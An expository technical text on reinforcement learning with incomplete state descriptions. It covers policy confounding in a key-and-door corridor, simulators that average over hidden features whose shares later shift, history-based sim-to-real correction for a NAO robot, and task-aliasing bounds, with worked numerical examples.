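A small number of visits to the hidden condition can leave it unclear whether a feature is missing or the errors are random slips. Suppose dry floors have established that the cart slips 10 per cent of the time, and the engineer initially puts the probability of a missing floor feature at 1 per cent. Each error on a wet floor multiplies the odds of a missing feature by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One such error raises the probability to 8 per cent, two to 45 per cent and three to 88 per cent. At a slip rate of 40 per cent, the factor is only 1.5, and a missing feature becomes the more likely explanation only after 12 errors in 12 wet trips. If one aisle in a hundred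 is wet, getting 12 wet trips takes about 1,200 trips in total.

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) derive a similar threshold for a repeated game in which noise sometimes reverses a player's intended move. With a noise rate of 10 per cent and a 99 per cent chance each round that the opponent's intentions stay friendly, their formula attributes up to five hostile moves in ten rounds to noise. Their player knows the noise rate, whereas GEM has to estimate it from the same actions.

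Random choices can completely hide a missing feature. Suppose the cart lacks the floor feature and picks its speed at random, so it is wrong half the time in either condition. A cart that sees the floor but slips half the time produces the same log. An observer can tell them apart by looking at decisions where the floor doesn't matter, because only the second cart would still slip.

Errors caused by a hidden condition may cluster in time. If all 10 wet trips fell on one rainy morning, the cart would make 10 errors in a row, whereas 10 random slips in 100 trips would form such a run about once in 190 billion logs. Statistical tests can look for this dependence on the past. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents one that checks whether a description is complete enough for reinforcement learning, though such tests become difficult when the description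 contains many continuous variables (*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). But if every floor is wet with the same probability whatever the last one was, only an observer who sees the floor can tell the missing feature from random slips, because a log without the floor would look the same in both cases.

An analyst who lacks the feature has a more basic problem, because the vector b has no entry for it. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) shows that two objects are enough to create the ambiguity. If a classifier can't distinguish two objects that have different labels, either one label is wrong or a feature that separates them is missing, and the analyst can't tell which from the data.

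When a model omits a cause, it tends to attribute that cause's effect to the causes it includes. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that went towards a light only because it could judge its position better there. A method with no term for uncertain perception inferred that the agent liked being near the light. Their own method, which has such a term, identified the right cause.

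A poor fit can at least be a sign that a feature is missing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) consider a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm closer to the table when the robot's model of human preferences doesn't include distance from the table. No preference in the model explains the pushes well, so the robot's confidence in its interpretation drops. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that if the available features explain a person's pushes fairly well, the robot may mistake the effect of a missing feature for slight noise.

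Even the clearest pattern doesn't prove that a sensor is missing. A cart with a working floor sensor but no training on wet floors could make the same errors, and GEM would mark the floor as unobservable.

### Evidence beyond a single log

Repeating the same situation can provide more evidence. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran language models at least 30 times on each task and divided their errors into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which is not. The split depends on what the tester holds fixed. If a cart fails on every wet floor and no dry one, its error over repeated trips on a wet floor is all bias. If the tester fixes only the description "clear" and 5 per cent of the floors are wet, 95 per cent of the squared error is variance.

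Another approach divides the noise into several kinds of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes a puzzle in which an agent wastes a key and can no longer reach the gem it wants. Human observers and a model that allows for short-sighted plans still inferred the agent's goal. The inferences of a model with only random action errors shifted towards a gem the agent could still reach. But Alanqary and colleagues assume that the agent and the observer have the same model of the environment, so a missing feature is not among the possible explanations.

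When people show a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop, their distance from the laptop may vary because they don't care about it or because they were concentrating on the cup. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that finds features that vary suspiciously and asks people for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a study with 12 people, when the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved its learned objective by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Without guidance, the objective got worse by 0.018, and watching the robot's own attempt first hardly helped. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the result doesn't show how well it can find one.

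When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early, but engineers can look for the cause in the trained network's internal activity. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, break this activity into components and match them to concepts such as "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next". If "gripper closing next" is active without "gripper near bowl", their program reports an early decision to close. They also checked whether the components affect behaviour. In one robot policy, forcing a component on made the arm move in the expected direction on at least 92 per cent of steps for 12 of 14 motion concepts.

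The same method could show whether a cart that speeds across wet floors has registered the water. But Ahmed and colleagues choose the list of concepts in advance, so someone would first have to think to include wet floors.

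## When a change of behaviour changes what a state description stands for

The warehouse cart's driving did not affect how many floors were wet. In other tasks, an agent's behaviour helps determine which real states a description stands for, so a description that works under one policy can fail under the next. The mix of states is right until behaviour changes, whereas the driving simulator's mix was wrong from the start. An agent may learn to ignore a feature because its own behaviour makes that feature redundant. A simulator that lacks a feature may also average over its values in the proportions seen in the past, which a new policy then changes.

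### A key that the agent stops checking

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls the agent's version of this problem policy confounding. One of its examples is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. In *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), the corridor has locations 0 to 6, and the agent observes its location and whether it has the key. It starts at location 2. Reaching the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and each step subtracts 0.01.

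An agent that has learned the task goes left for the key and then right to the door, so it always has the key from location 3 onwards. From that point, location alone predicts the reward as well as location and key together, so a neural network may learn to ignore the key. If it does, it has created its own state map, which merges "location 6 with the key" and "location 6 without the key" into one agent state. This does no harm while the agent follows its usual path, because it is never at location 6 without the key.

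In the evaluation, the agent starts at location 6 without the key. It should first go left to fetch the key, but if it goes by location alone, it moves right and earns nothing. The rules of the corridor are the same as before, and the agent could have reached this real state in training by heading right from the start without fetching the key. Suau and colleagues therefore use the term out-of-trajectory generalisation for the ability to cope with unusual routes through a familiar environment. They also describe an imaginary office robot that makes copies in the printer room and fetches coffee by a separate corridor. When an obstacle blocks that corridor, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and comes back with a copy.

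### Observing a location and setting it

One can observe that a trained agent is at location 6, or one can put it there. The definition of policy confounding compares the two. With φ(s) for the agent's description of real state s, a policy π confounds the description if, for some state and action,

R^π(φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(φ(s)), a),

or if the probabilities of the next description differ in the same way. The left side is the reward that follows the description when the agent keeps to π. The symbol "do" comes from the study of causation and stands for an intervention. Here it means setting the features in the description to given values and allowing every real state that fits them, whether or not the policy ever leads there.

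On the habitual path, moving right from location 6 gives a reward of 1. Setting only the location to 6 doesn't determine whether the agent has the key, so the reward is either 1 or 0. (Suau writes ±1, but under the paper's rules the reward at the door is 0 without the key.) The right side of the formula is a single number only if someone specifies how often the agent has the key. In their proof, Suau and colleagues treat the two sides as equal only if every real state behind the description gives the same reward. The definition is therefore as broad as that of a blind spot, since one real state with a different reward is enough, however unlikely the agent is to reach it.

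In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things occur together. The policy is a confounder in the corridor because it determines both where the agent goes and what it picks up on the way. Being at location 6 is therefore correlated with having the key, although being there doesn't supply the key.

Suau and colleagues call a description minimal if it correctly predicts rewards and its own next value in every state, and would fail to do so with any feature removed. They also prove that if a description with fewer features than a minimal one still predicts correctly in the states a policy visits, then the policy confounds it. Otherwise, the smaller description would predict correctly in every state, and the larger one would not be minimal.

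### Results off the habitual path

The 2023 experiments used a version of the corridor and two other small grid worlds. In the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of 1; the other gives −1. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location alone identifies the right goal. In the evaluation version, ice pushes the agent from one path to the other. In the third world, Diversion, the agent observes its row and column and learns to stay in the top row. A sign in the evaluation version forces it into the bottom row.

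Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, which learns only from the latest policy's data, and DQN, which also learns from a store of older experience. In all three worlds, PPO's evaluation score rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN performed optimally in both versions. But when it kept only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, its score on the ice fell too, because the store no longer included its early exploration.

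A lower score on the ice doesn't prove that the agent had forgotten the signal, so the researchers swapped green for purple in the PPO agent's memory, changing nothing else, and measured how much its action probabilities shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the swap shifted them a lot in the upper right corner, near the goals. After 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the starting position. The agent had learned to use the signal where it chose its goal, then stopped using it there.

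Random actions can keep unusual states in the data. Replacing 20 per cent of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the T-Maze and in Diversion, but not in the corridor. Suau's figures for the later version of the corridor suggest why it failed there.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
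|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

When there are two possible moves, an agent that acts at random a fifth of the time still takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. It then lacks the key on only about one in a thousand visits to location 6, so it gets hardly any experience of being there without the key.

### How the advantage function helps

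The last two columns of the table concern a quantity that many learning algorithms use. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the state, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Algorithms subtract V because this makes their updates less erratic. Suau shows that it also counteracts policy confounding. If the agent estimates V from its description alone, then

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃].

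P(s, a | φ(s)) is the share of the pair of real state s and action a among all the state-action pairs that occur under the same description, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. The more common a pair becomes, the more the first bracket shrinks its advantage.

In 10,000 visits to location 6, an agent that takes the best action 80 per cent of the time moves right about 7,976 times with the key and six times without it. If the algorithm weights its updates by raw action values, the moves with the key have a total weight of 7,976 and those without it have none, because moving right without the key has a value of 0. If it uses advantages instead, the totals are about 120 and −6. The common case still dominates, but by much less, and the rare case now counts against moving right.

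Subtracting V does not change the average update over all possible samples. It matters in practice because each update uses a limited batch of experience, which may not include any visits without the key.

In the same three worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and evaluation versions, while those trained on raw values did poorly in evaluation. The PPO agents in the 2023 experiments had also used advantages, but they failed. Suau suspects that a common extra step, rescaling the advantages within each batch, removed the effect of using them. Adding this step to the new agents spoiled their evaluation results. Larger batches helped agents trained on raw values in the corridor and in Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

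The explanation is less clear than the result because, in the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages also kept using several equally short routes, which by itself makes location a poorer guide to the signal. The three worlds were built to provoke the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger tasks. However, Suau and colleagues cite some evidence from richer environments, where game-playing agents in earlier studies relied on a timer or on background clouds that happened to track their progress.

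### A simulator that is right about the past

The corridor agent could have learned to use the key again, because the key was still among its inputs. A policy trained in a simulator that lacks the feature can rely only on an average over past cases. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study simulators of this kind in *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist*, which they later revised under the title *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*.

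In the revised version, the average real reward is θ(x, a, u), which depends on the agent state x, the action a and a hidden feature u. The simulator contains only

θ_sim(x, a) = Σ θ(x, a, u) ν_sim(u | x), summed over u,

where ν_sim(u | x) is the share of past cases in agent state x that had the hidden value u. These shares are the weights behind the merged description, and by assumption the simulator has them exactly right for the past. It averages its transition probabilities in the same way. At a later time t the shares are ν_t(u | x), so the true average differs from the simulator's by

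Σ θ(x, a, u) [ν_t(u | x) − ν_sim(u | x)].

If the shares stay the same, the error is zero, no matter how strongly the reward depends on the hidden feature. A test against historical averages would therefore show no error.

### A short cut that fills up

As an invented example, suppose that carts can take either a regular route, which pays 0, or a short cut through a loading bay. The short cut pays 1 if the bay is free and −3 if it is busy, but the carts' description has no feature for this. The bay was busy on 20 per cent of past trips through it, so the simulator gives the short cut a value of

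0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2.

This is more than 0, so the new policy sends every cart through the bay. If the share of busy trips then rises to 40 per cent, the true value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6. If q is the share of busy trips, the value is 1 − 4q, which is zero at q = 25 per cent.

The carts themselves can cause the rise. Suppose one cart in three used the short cut in the past. Suppose also that 10 per cent of trips are busy when there is almost no traffic, and that this share rises steadily to 40 per cent when every cart goes that way.

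| Carts using the short cut | Busy trips | Value of a trip through the bay | Average over all carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 10% | 0.6 | 0 |
| one in four | 17.5% | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| one in three | 20% | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| half | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| all | 40% | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The best plan is to send one cart in four. A policy can do this by randomising, but not by giving every cart the same instruction. As in the two-state problem, randomising helps because the policy affects the mix of states.

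Refitting the simulator to the latest data would not lead to this plan. With every cart in the bay, the new estimate would be −0.6, so the next policy would send none there. The bay would then empty and a trip through it would be worth 0.6, but the estimate would stay at −0.6 because no carts would go through the bay to provide new data.

The share of busy trips can also rise without any change in the bay. Suppose the bay is busy 40 per cent of the time and human drivers used to look before turning in. Out of 1,000 drivers, 600 found it free and used it. Of the 400 who found it busy, 150 used it anyway. The records contain 750 trips, 20 per cent of them busy, with an average reward of 0.2. A cart that can't see whether the bay is busy makes all 1,000 trips, and its average reward is −0.6.

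The first version of the paper by Parikh and colleagues deals with this second problem, using the example of a programme that sends out vans for HIV testing. If its operators sent vans to a neighbourhood only when they had reason to think infections were high there, the records would overstate how many cases a van would find on an ordinary visit. A simulator fitted to those records would overstate them too, and more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

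### How large a shift matters

When a hidden feature has two values, the error in an action's score is the difference between the action's two rewards times the change in the share. The short cut's rewards differ by 4 and the share changed by 0.2, so the error is 0.8.

An error changes the best choice only if it exceeds the action's lead over the alternatives. The short cut leads the regular route by 0.2, so a shift in the share of 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, or five percentage points, cancels that lead. An action that paid 0.4 or −0.6 would also score 0.2 at the historical share, but would break even only after a shift of 20 points. The simulator gives both actions the same score, and nothing in it shows that the short cut is much more sensitive to a shift.

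When the feature has many values, Parikh and colleagues bound the error in the average reward by

2B × TV(ν_t, ν_sim),

where B is the largest possible size of a reward and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the short-cut example this is 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2, half as much again as the true error.

There is also a bound on the loss from keeping the simulator's policy instead of the best fixed one. If the share is 40 per cent whatever the carts do, and each trip has no later consequences, the bound is twice the error, or 1.6 per trip, while the actual loss is 0.6. Over longer tasks without discounting, the part of the bound due to wrong rewards grows in proportion to the number of steps. The part due to wrong transitions grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because an early wrong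 transition affects every later step. The bounds are most useful for showing that a very small shift does little damage over a short period.

### What real-world data would reveal

A shift that harms the action in use shows up in the ordinary records. An alarm set to go off at 16 or more busy trips out of 50 has a 90 per cent chance of doing so if the true share of busy trips has risen to 40 per cent, and a 3 per cent chance if it is still 20 per cent. Detecting a rise to only 26 per cent with 90 per cent probability takes about 410 trips, even with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. But at that share the short cut loses only 0.04 per trip.

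The corridor agent's records are less helpful because it always arrives at location 6 with the key. Someone has to put it there without the key, or change the key's entry in its input, to see whether its action changes.

Ordinary records can also miss a shift that improves an action nobody takes. Parikh and colleagues construct a case in which the agent's own behaviour causes such a shift. The agent chooses between a₀ and a₁, and the simulator correctly rates a₀ higher at the start by Δ₀. Each use of a₀ raises the reward of a₁ by D but leaves the reward of a₀ unchanged. The agent keeps choosing a₀, and its records match the simulator perfectly. After T₀ = Δ₀ / D steps, a₁ has caught up. If the task runs from step 0 to step T, the agent's total loss compared with the best fixed plan is at least

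D × ((T + 1 − T₀) / 2)² − D / 4.

With D = 0.1 and Δ₀ = 1, a₁ catches up after ten steps. By T = 100 the loss is 207, the amount a planner would gain by switching to a₁ after 55 steps. By T = 1,000 the loss is at least 24,552, about 119 times as much for a task ten times as long. Refitting the simulator doesn't help, however often the engineers do it, because they never get data on a₁.

Sometimes engineers can work out the hidden share from the rewards of the actions in use. Suppose that the regular route gives a reward of 0 when the bay is free and −0.5 when it is busy, because of the queue outside. If the average reward on the regular route is −0.2, the bay is busy 40 per cent of the time, and the short cut is therefore worth −0.6, even if no cart has tried it. If the regular route gives 0 in either case, its rewards can't be used to work out how often the bay is busy. In general, the known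 rewards of the actions in use, together with the fact that the shares add up to 1, must provide as many independent equations as the hidden feature has values. Engineers can use this method only if they know how rewards depend on a feature that their records omit.

Otherwise someone has to try the neglected action, which loses some reward even if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that if each try loses at least c while the simulator is still right, a method with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 90 per cent chance of detection has an expected loss of at least 0.85c. This is only a minimum, since one try is rarely enough to tell whether anything has changed when rewards are noisy.

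They compared ways of collecting such data in a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. The hidden feature was the level of demand. A machine can't sell more than it holds, so after a rise in demand its records didn't show what a larger order would have earned. The table gives each strategy's result relative to always following the original simulator's policy, for the setting where the shift was widespread and unsold stock was expensive.

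| Strategy | Median after a hidden rise in demand | No change in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Planned one-day tests on some machines | +72.0% | −1.1% |
| Refitting to ordinary records | +50.9% | +0.7% |
| Thompson sampling, which acts on random draws from the plausible models | +49.7% | −94.7% |
| UCB, which favours orders with little data | +34.8% | −26.4% |

Planned tests were less consistently superior than the medians suggest. Their lead over refitting was 21 per cent at one of the five speeds of change, 10 per cent at another and at most 5 per cent at the rest. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy gained more than 4 per cent. Choosing tests at random worked about as well as choosing those with the highest simulated gain. The simulator was useful mainly for deciding whether to test at all and for estimating the cost beforehand.

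In these simulations, demand changed regardless of how the machines were stocked. A small test is less informative when the policy itself causes the shift. If engineers sent an extra 5 per cent of all carts through the loading bay, the share of busy trips would rise only from 20 to 21.5 per cent. A trip would still be worth 0.14, so the test would look like a success, although sending every cart would lower the value to −0.6. The theorems on testing don't cover this case if each cart counts as a separate unit, because they assume that one unit's actions don't affect another's results. Engineers could compare trials at several levels of traffic and extrapolate, but detecting the rise to 21.5 per cent at the same error rates as before would take about 6,200 trips.

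## A humanoid robot trained in a point-mass simulator

Engineers sometimes leave features out of a simulator on purpose. Deng and colleagues trained policies for the NAO, a small humanoid robot, in a simulator that represents the whole robot as a point moving across a plane. The simulator's state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, while the robot's state has 30, including its joint positions. A simulator this simple is easy to build, and the researchers wanted to know whether a policy trained in it could still control the real robot.

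Training a walking robot on physical hardware is rarely practical. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation and a lot of damage. The point-mass simulator has no motors or legs, and even detailed simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of torque, whereas real motors respond with a delay and have limits.

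A NAO that is walking steadily and one that has just changed direction abruptly can have the same position and velocity. The steady robot can keep walking, while the unsteady one needs to regain its balance. A memoryless policy that receives only position and velocity must give both the same command. When Deng and colleagues sent identical velocity commands to the simulated point and the real robot, the point followed them perfectly and the robot strayed from the path.

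### Why correcting single transitions fails

A common remedy for an inaccurate simulator is to correct it with real data. Engineers record the robot's movements and fit a correction that brings the simulator's next state closer to the real one, given the current state and action. This can fix wrong parameter values, but if features are missing, the current description doesn't determine what the correction should be. With xᵢ for the agent state at step i and aᵢ for the action, on the real robot generally

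P(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ, aᵢ) ≠ P(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁).

The previous state and command carry information about the robot's stance that the current four numbers lack, so the description is no longer Markov.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the NAO drifts 10 cm sideways on the step after a sharp turn and doesn't drift otherwise, and that one recorded step in five follows a sharp turn. The one-step correction with the smallest squared error then moves the simulated robot 2 cm sideways on every step, which never matches the real drift. A policy that passes walls with 5 cm to spare does well in this simulator, but the real robot hits any wall it passes on that side just after a sharp turn.

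A correction could instead add the full 10 cm of drift at random on one step in five, replacing a systematic error with a random one. The policy would then learn to keep its distance from walls, but not to turn more gently, because the simulated drift would be just as likely after a gentle turn as after a sharp one. The drift rate would also be wrong for any policy that turned more or less often than the robot did in the recordings.

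If the correction depends on the previous state and command, it can add 10 cm after a sharp turn and nothing otherwise. The policy can then learn to turn gently near walls.

### How ASTRA uses history

Deng and colleagues call their method ASTRA. They record the real robot's states, commands and rewards. For each recorded transition, they set the simulator to the agent state φ(s), give it the same command and note its next state. Comparing the real and simulated transitions shows how far off the simulator was at that step.

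A recurrent network then processes the history of agent states and commands and summarises it in a vector, z. From z and the latest command, the network learns to predict three things:

- **The next agent state.** The simulator's own prediction is an additional input, so the network learns a correction to it. The loss, L_abs, is the squared distance from the real robot's next agent state.
- **The reward on the real robot.** The loss, L_rew, is again the squared error.
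- **The next z.** The network predicts a normal distribution, and the loss, L_trans, is high if the z that follows was improbable under it.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses:

L = λ₁L_trans + λ₂L_rew + λ₃L_abs.

Only L_abs is needed to correct the simulator. The other two losses draw on the concept of an information state. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha et al., 2022) defines this as a function of history that is sufficient to compute the expected reward and predict its own next value. A z with both properties would be a Markov state, so a policy could choose its actions from z alone. A network trained only to predict the next position might discard a detail that hardly affects that position but matters for later rewards.

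The policy then trains in the corrected simulator. At each step it chooses a command based on z, the simulator moves the point, and the network adjusts the point's new state and supplies the reward. Training can therefore include the drift after a sharp turn, although the simulator still doesn't model the robot's legs.

On the real robot, a second encoder converts the robot's own measurements into the same kind of vector. In the maze task, these measurements included the robot's rotation, which the point mass lacks, so the results on the robot do not test memory alone.

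### Results on the robot

In one task, the NAO had to walk through a maze to a goal zone with a radius of 0.3 metres without touching a wall. In the other, it had 30 seconds to kick a ball into a goal. Deng and colleagues recorded 50 walks for the maze and rotated and shifted them to make 200. For the ball task, they recorded 200 sequences of random behaviour. They trained each method three times and ran 20 trials per training run.

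Several of the other methods use domain randomisation, which varies the simulator at random during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions.

| Method | How it prepares the policy | Maze | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | no adjustment | 27% | 7% |
| Basic domain randomisation | random changes to commands | 33% | 12% |
| COMPASS | wider randomisation, including friction | 50% | 40% |
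| Rapid Motor Adaptation | estimates physical parameters from recent history | 51% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | direct transfer, then more training on real data | 31% | 8% |
| Real data only | no simulator | 17% | 5% |
| NAS | history-based correction of the next state only | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | also predicts rewards and the next z | 73% | 56% |

Basic randomisation was hardly better than direct transfer. Its six-point lead in the maze means little, since its success rate had a standard deviation of 31 points across the three training runs. One likely reason it helped so little is that random changes to commands prepare a policy for errors that can happen at any time, whereas a robot's drift after a turn depends on what it has just done. The wider randomisation in COMPASS worked about as well as NAS, so acting more cautiously in general can also help a policy.

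ASTRA's lead is clearer in the maze than in the ball task, where the results for COMPASS and NAS had standard deviations of 25 and 22 points. Deng and colleagues suggest that policies with shorter routes cut corners too tightly. Successful walks averaged 9.3 metres with basic randomisation and 12.3 metres with ASTRA. But COMPASS and NAS took slightly longer routes than ASTRA and still failed about half the time, so longer routes alone don't explain ASTRA's success. ASTRA failed in 27 per cent of maze trials, and the success rate doesn't show whether those failures recurred in the same stances.

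The full method succeeded in 40 per cent of trials with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with several turns. Removing only the loss for predicting the next z lowered the rate to 35 per cent, and removing only the reward loss lowered it to 29 per cent. Removing both, which amounts to NAS, lowered it to 27 per cent.

Deng and colleagues also tested transfer to a simulated humanoid from three simpler simulators, using only policies with recurrent memory. The simplest simulator treated the upper body as one rigid piece. Policies trained there without correction, including those trained with randomisation, lasted no more than 63 steps on the full humanoid. Memory alone did not prevent this, presumably because past observations in that simulator contained no information about the missing features. All methods did better when the simulator included every joint. The researchers conclude that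 keeping the essential features in the description is the most effective approach.

### Task aliasing

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove a lower bound on the loss when an agent doesn't know which of several environments it is in. They call this problem "task aliasing". The hidden feature is the environment itself, and their proposition has three conditions:

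1. Training can include either of two environments.
2. The two environments share a state, s.
3. In s, action a₁ is better than a₂ by at least δ in one environment, and a₂ is better than a₁ by at least δ in the other, with δ > 0.

Any policy that chooses its action from the state alone then has an expected loss of at least δ/2 at s in one of the two environments. Let p be the probability that it chooses a₁. It loses at least (1 − p)δ in the environment where a₁ is better and at least pδ in the one where a₂ is better. These add up to δ, so at least one is δ/2 or more, however much data the policy is trained on.

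As an invented example, a robot may be on carpet or on smooth tiles, and its description doesn't include the type of floor.

| Action | Value on carpet | Value on tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Long steps | 10 | 2 |
| Short steps | 4 | 8 |
| Medium steps | 8 | 7 |

If the robot can choose only between long and short steps, δ is 6. Choosing by coin toss loses 3 on average on either floor, while always taking long steps loses nothing on carpet and 6 on tiles. No mixture of long and short steps brings both average losses below 3.

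Medium steps lose only 2 on carpet and 1 on tiles, so they escape the bound. The proof assumes that the policy chooses only between a₁ and a₂, a condition that the proposition doesn't state. With more actions, the bound still holds if each action's losses in the two environments add up to at least δ. The losses for medium steps add up to only 3. (Stopping one step short of the fruit in Catcher was a similar compromise.)

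The bound applies to the worse of the two environments, so the average loss can be much smaller if that environment is rare.

Han and Feng's own method estimates the environment from recent transitions and acts cautiously while the estimate is poor. They tested it on a simulated navigation task with a limit of 10 on a measure of unsafe behaviour. In new environments, their method scored 8.9, compared with 35.9 for domain randomisation, but it earned less reward, 50 compared with 83. When they removed the initial caution, the agent exceeded the limit at first and became safer only as it gathered evidence.

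### When history can separate merged states

Memory can separate the members of an alias class only if they have produced different observations before the decision is due. The agent's own actions also count if it remembers them, as they did in the two-state problem. With h for the hidden feature and "record" for everything the agent has observed and done so far, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | record) ∝ P(h) × P(record | h).

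If the record is equally probable for every value of h, the agent learns nothing about h from it, however long it is. If the record is possible for only one value, the agent can be certain of h. In most cases the record makes some values more likely without ruling out the rest.

A robot's recent motion can indicate whether it is unsteady. Suppose the NAO is unsteady on 90 per cent of steps after a sharp turn and on 5 per cent of other steps, and that one step in five follows a sharp turn. A policy without memory can only assign every step the average 22 per cent chance of unsteadiness, while a policy that remembers the last command can distinguish steps with a 90 per cent chance from those with a 5 per cent chance.

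*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which remembering one value is enough. A controller has to keep a number close to zero. At each step, one environment multiplies the number by 1.1 and the other multiplies it by −1.1, and the controller adds a correction. If the correction is a fixed multiple k of the current number, k must lie between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first environment and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no single k works in both.

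A correction of −0.21 times the previous number works in both environments. Suppose the current number is 1 and there was no correction or disturbance on the last step. If the factor is 1.1, the previous number was 0.91, so the correction is −0.19 and the next number is 0.91. If the factor is −1.1, the previous number was −0.91, so the correction is +0.19 and the next number is −0.91. The current number is the same in both environments, but the previous one gives the correction the right sign. Chen, Hu and Jin also stress the importance of memory for policies trained in many versions of a simulator in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021).

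*Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) defines the ideal case, an m-step decodable task, as one where the last m observations and the actions between them always determine the real state. For example, one camera image may show where a robot is, but it takes a few recent images to also show how fast it is moving. Treating this short history as the state makes the process Markov again, and the best policy for the new process is also the best for the original task. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly with m. With 100 possible observations, 4 actions and m = 3, there are up to 100³ × 4² = 16 million.

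Real tasks may not meet this standard. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) measures the shortfall by the average probability that the most likely real state, given the whole history, is wrong. In simulated walking tasks, their networks kept making errors when predicting the real state from observations, especially early in an episode, when there was little history to use. Song and colleagues note that imperfect training could also cause such errors. An incomplete history can still be useful. In tests for *VIRAL* (2025), which trains humanoids to walk and handle objects using camera images, policies with a history consistently did better than one that used a single step.

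Some hidden features don't affect a robot's observations until the robot reaches them. Suppose the NAO is walking on carpet towards tiles that are wet 5 per cent of the time. If nothing it observes on the carpet depends on the water, the chance that the tiles are wet is still 5 per cent after a thousand steps. The first slip is evidence of water, so memory can help with later steps, but not with the first step onto the tiles.

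*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which a hidden mode affects rewards but never the probabilities of the visible transitions. If the agent doesn't know the initial mode and can't observe rewards during the task, it can't learn from its observations which mode it started in. It can only keep a probability for each mode and update these as the mode changes. Zhang and colleagues also prove that recorded data may not be enough to identify the modes, because the data may not include any action that distinguishes them.

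An agent can sometimes get the missing evidence by acting. The NAO could test the tiles with one foot before putting its weight on them. But it would have to learn to do this, and it has no reason to in a simulator where every tile is dry.

### What ASTRA needs

ASTRA requires a known state map, because the engineers must set the simulator to the agent state that corresponds to each recorded real state. This is difficult if the robot works directly from camera images. *BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) presents a later method that learns a shared summary of simulator and real-world histories from raw observations such as images. A real robot arm trained this way pushed a T-shaped block into position in 50 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent for direct transfer. The engineers still needed printed markers to match the simulator's starting positions to the real ones when they collected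 paired data.

Pairing can also introduce new aliasing. If the real gripper grasps an object and the simulated one drops it, the two histories no longer describe equivalent situations. Deng and Hanna point out that their training method still pushes both histories towards the same summary, which makes it harder for a policy to tell a firm grasp from a failed one.

Both methods also need real-world data that include the relevant situations. For the simulated humanoid, random commands led to immediate failure, so Deng and colleagues collected data with a partly trained policy. More recordings of the same behaviour may add little. In the four-legged robot's maze, increasing the recordings from 150 to 300 improved the success rate by less than 10 per cent. If the NAO never turned sharply in the recordings, ASTRA would have no examples of the drift, and its policy might learn to turn sharply next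 to a wall. If every recording came from a dry floor, the corrected simulator would have no slips on wet tiles, even if they could be predicted from the real robot's earlier movements.

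## Two road collisions and the categories the vehicles used

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi dragged another along a street in San Francisco. Neither collision is known to have resulted from training in a simulator. But investigators of both collisions published how the vehicle's software had represented the scene, so readers can check which real situations it represented the same way and how the vehicle responded.

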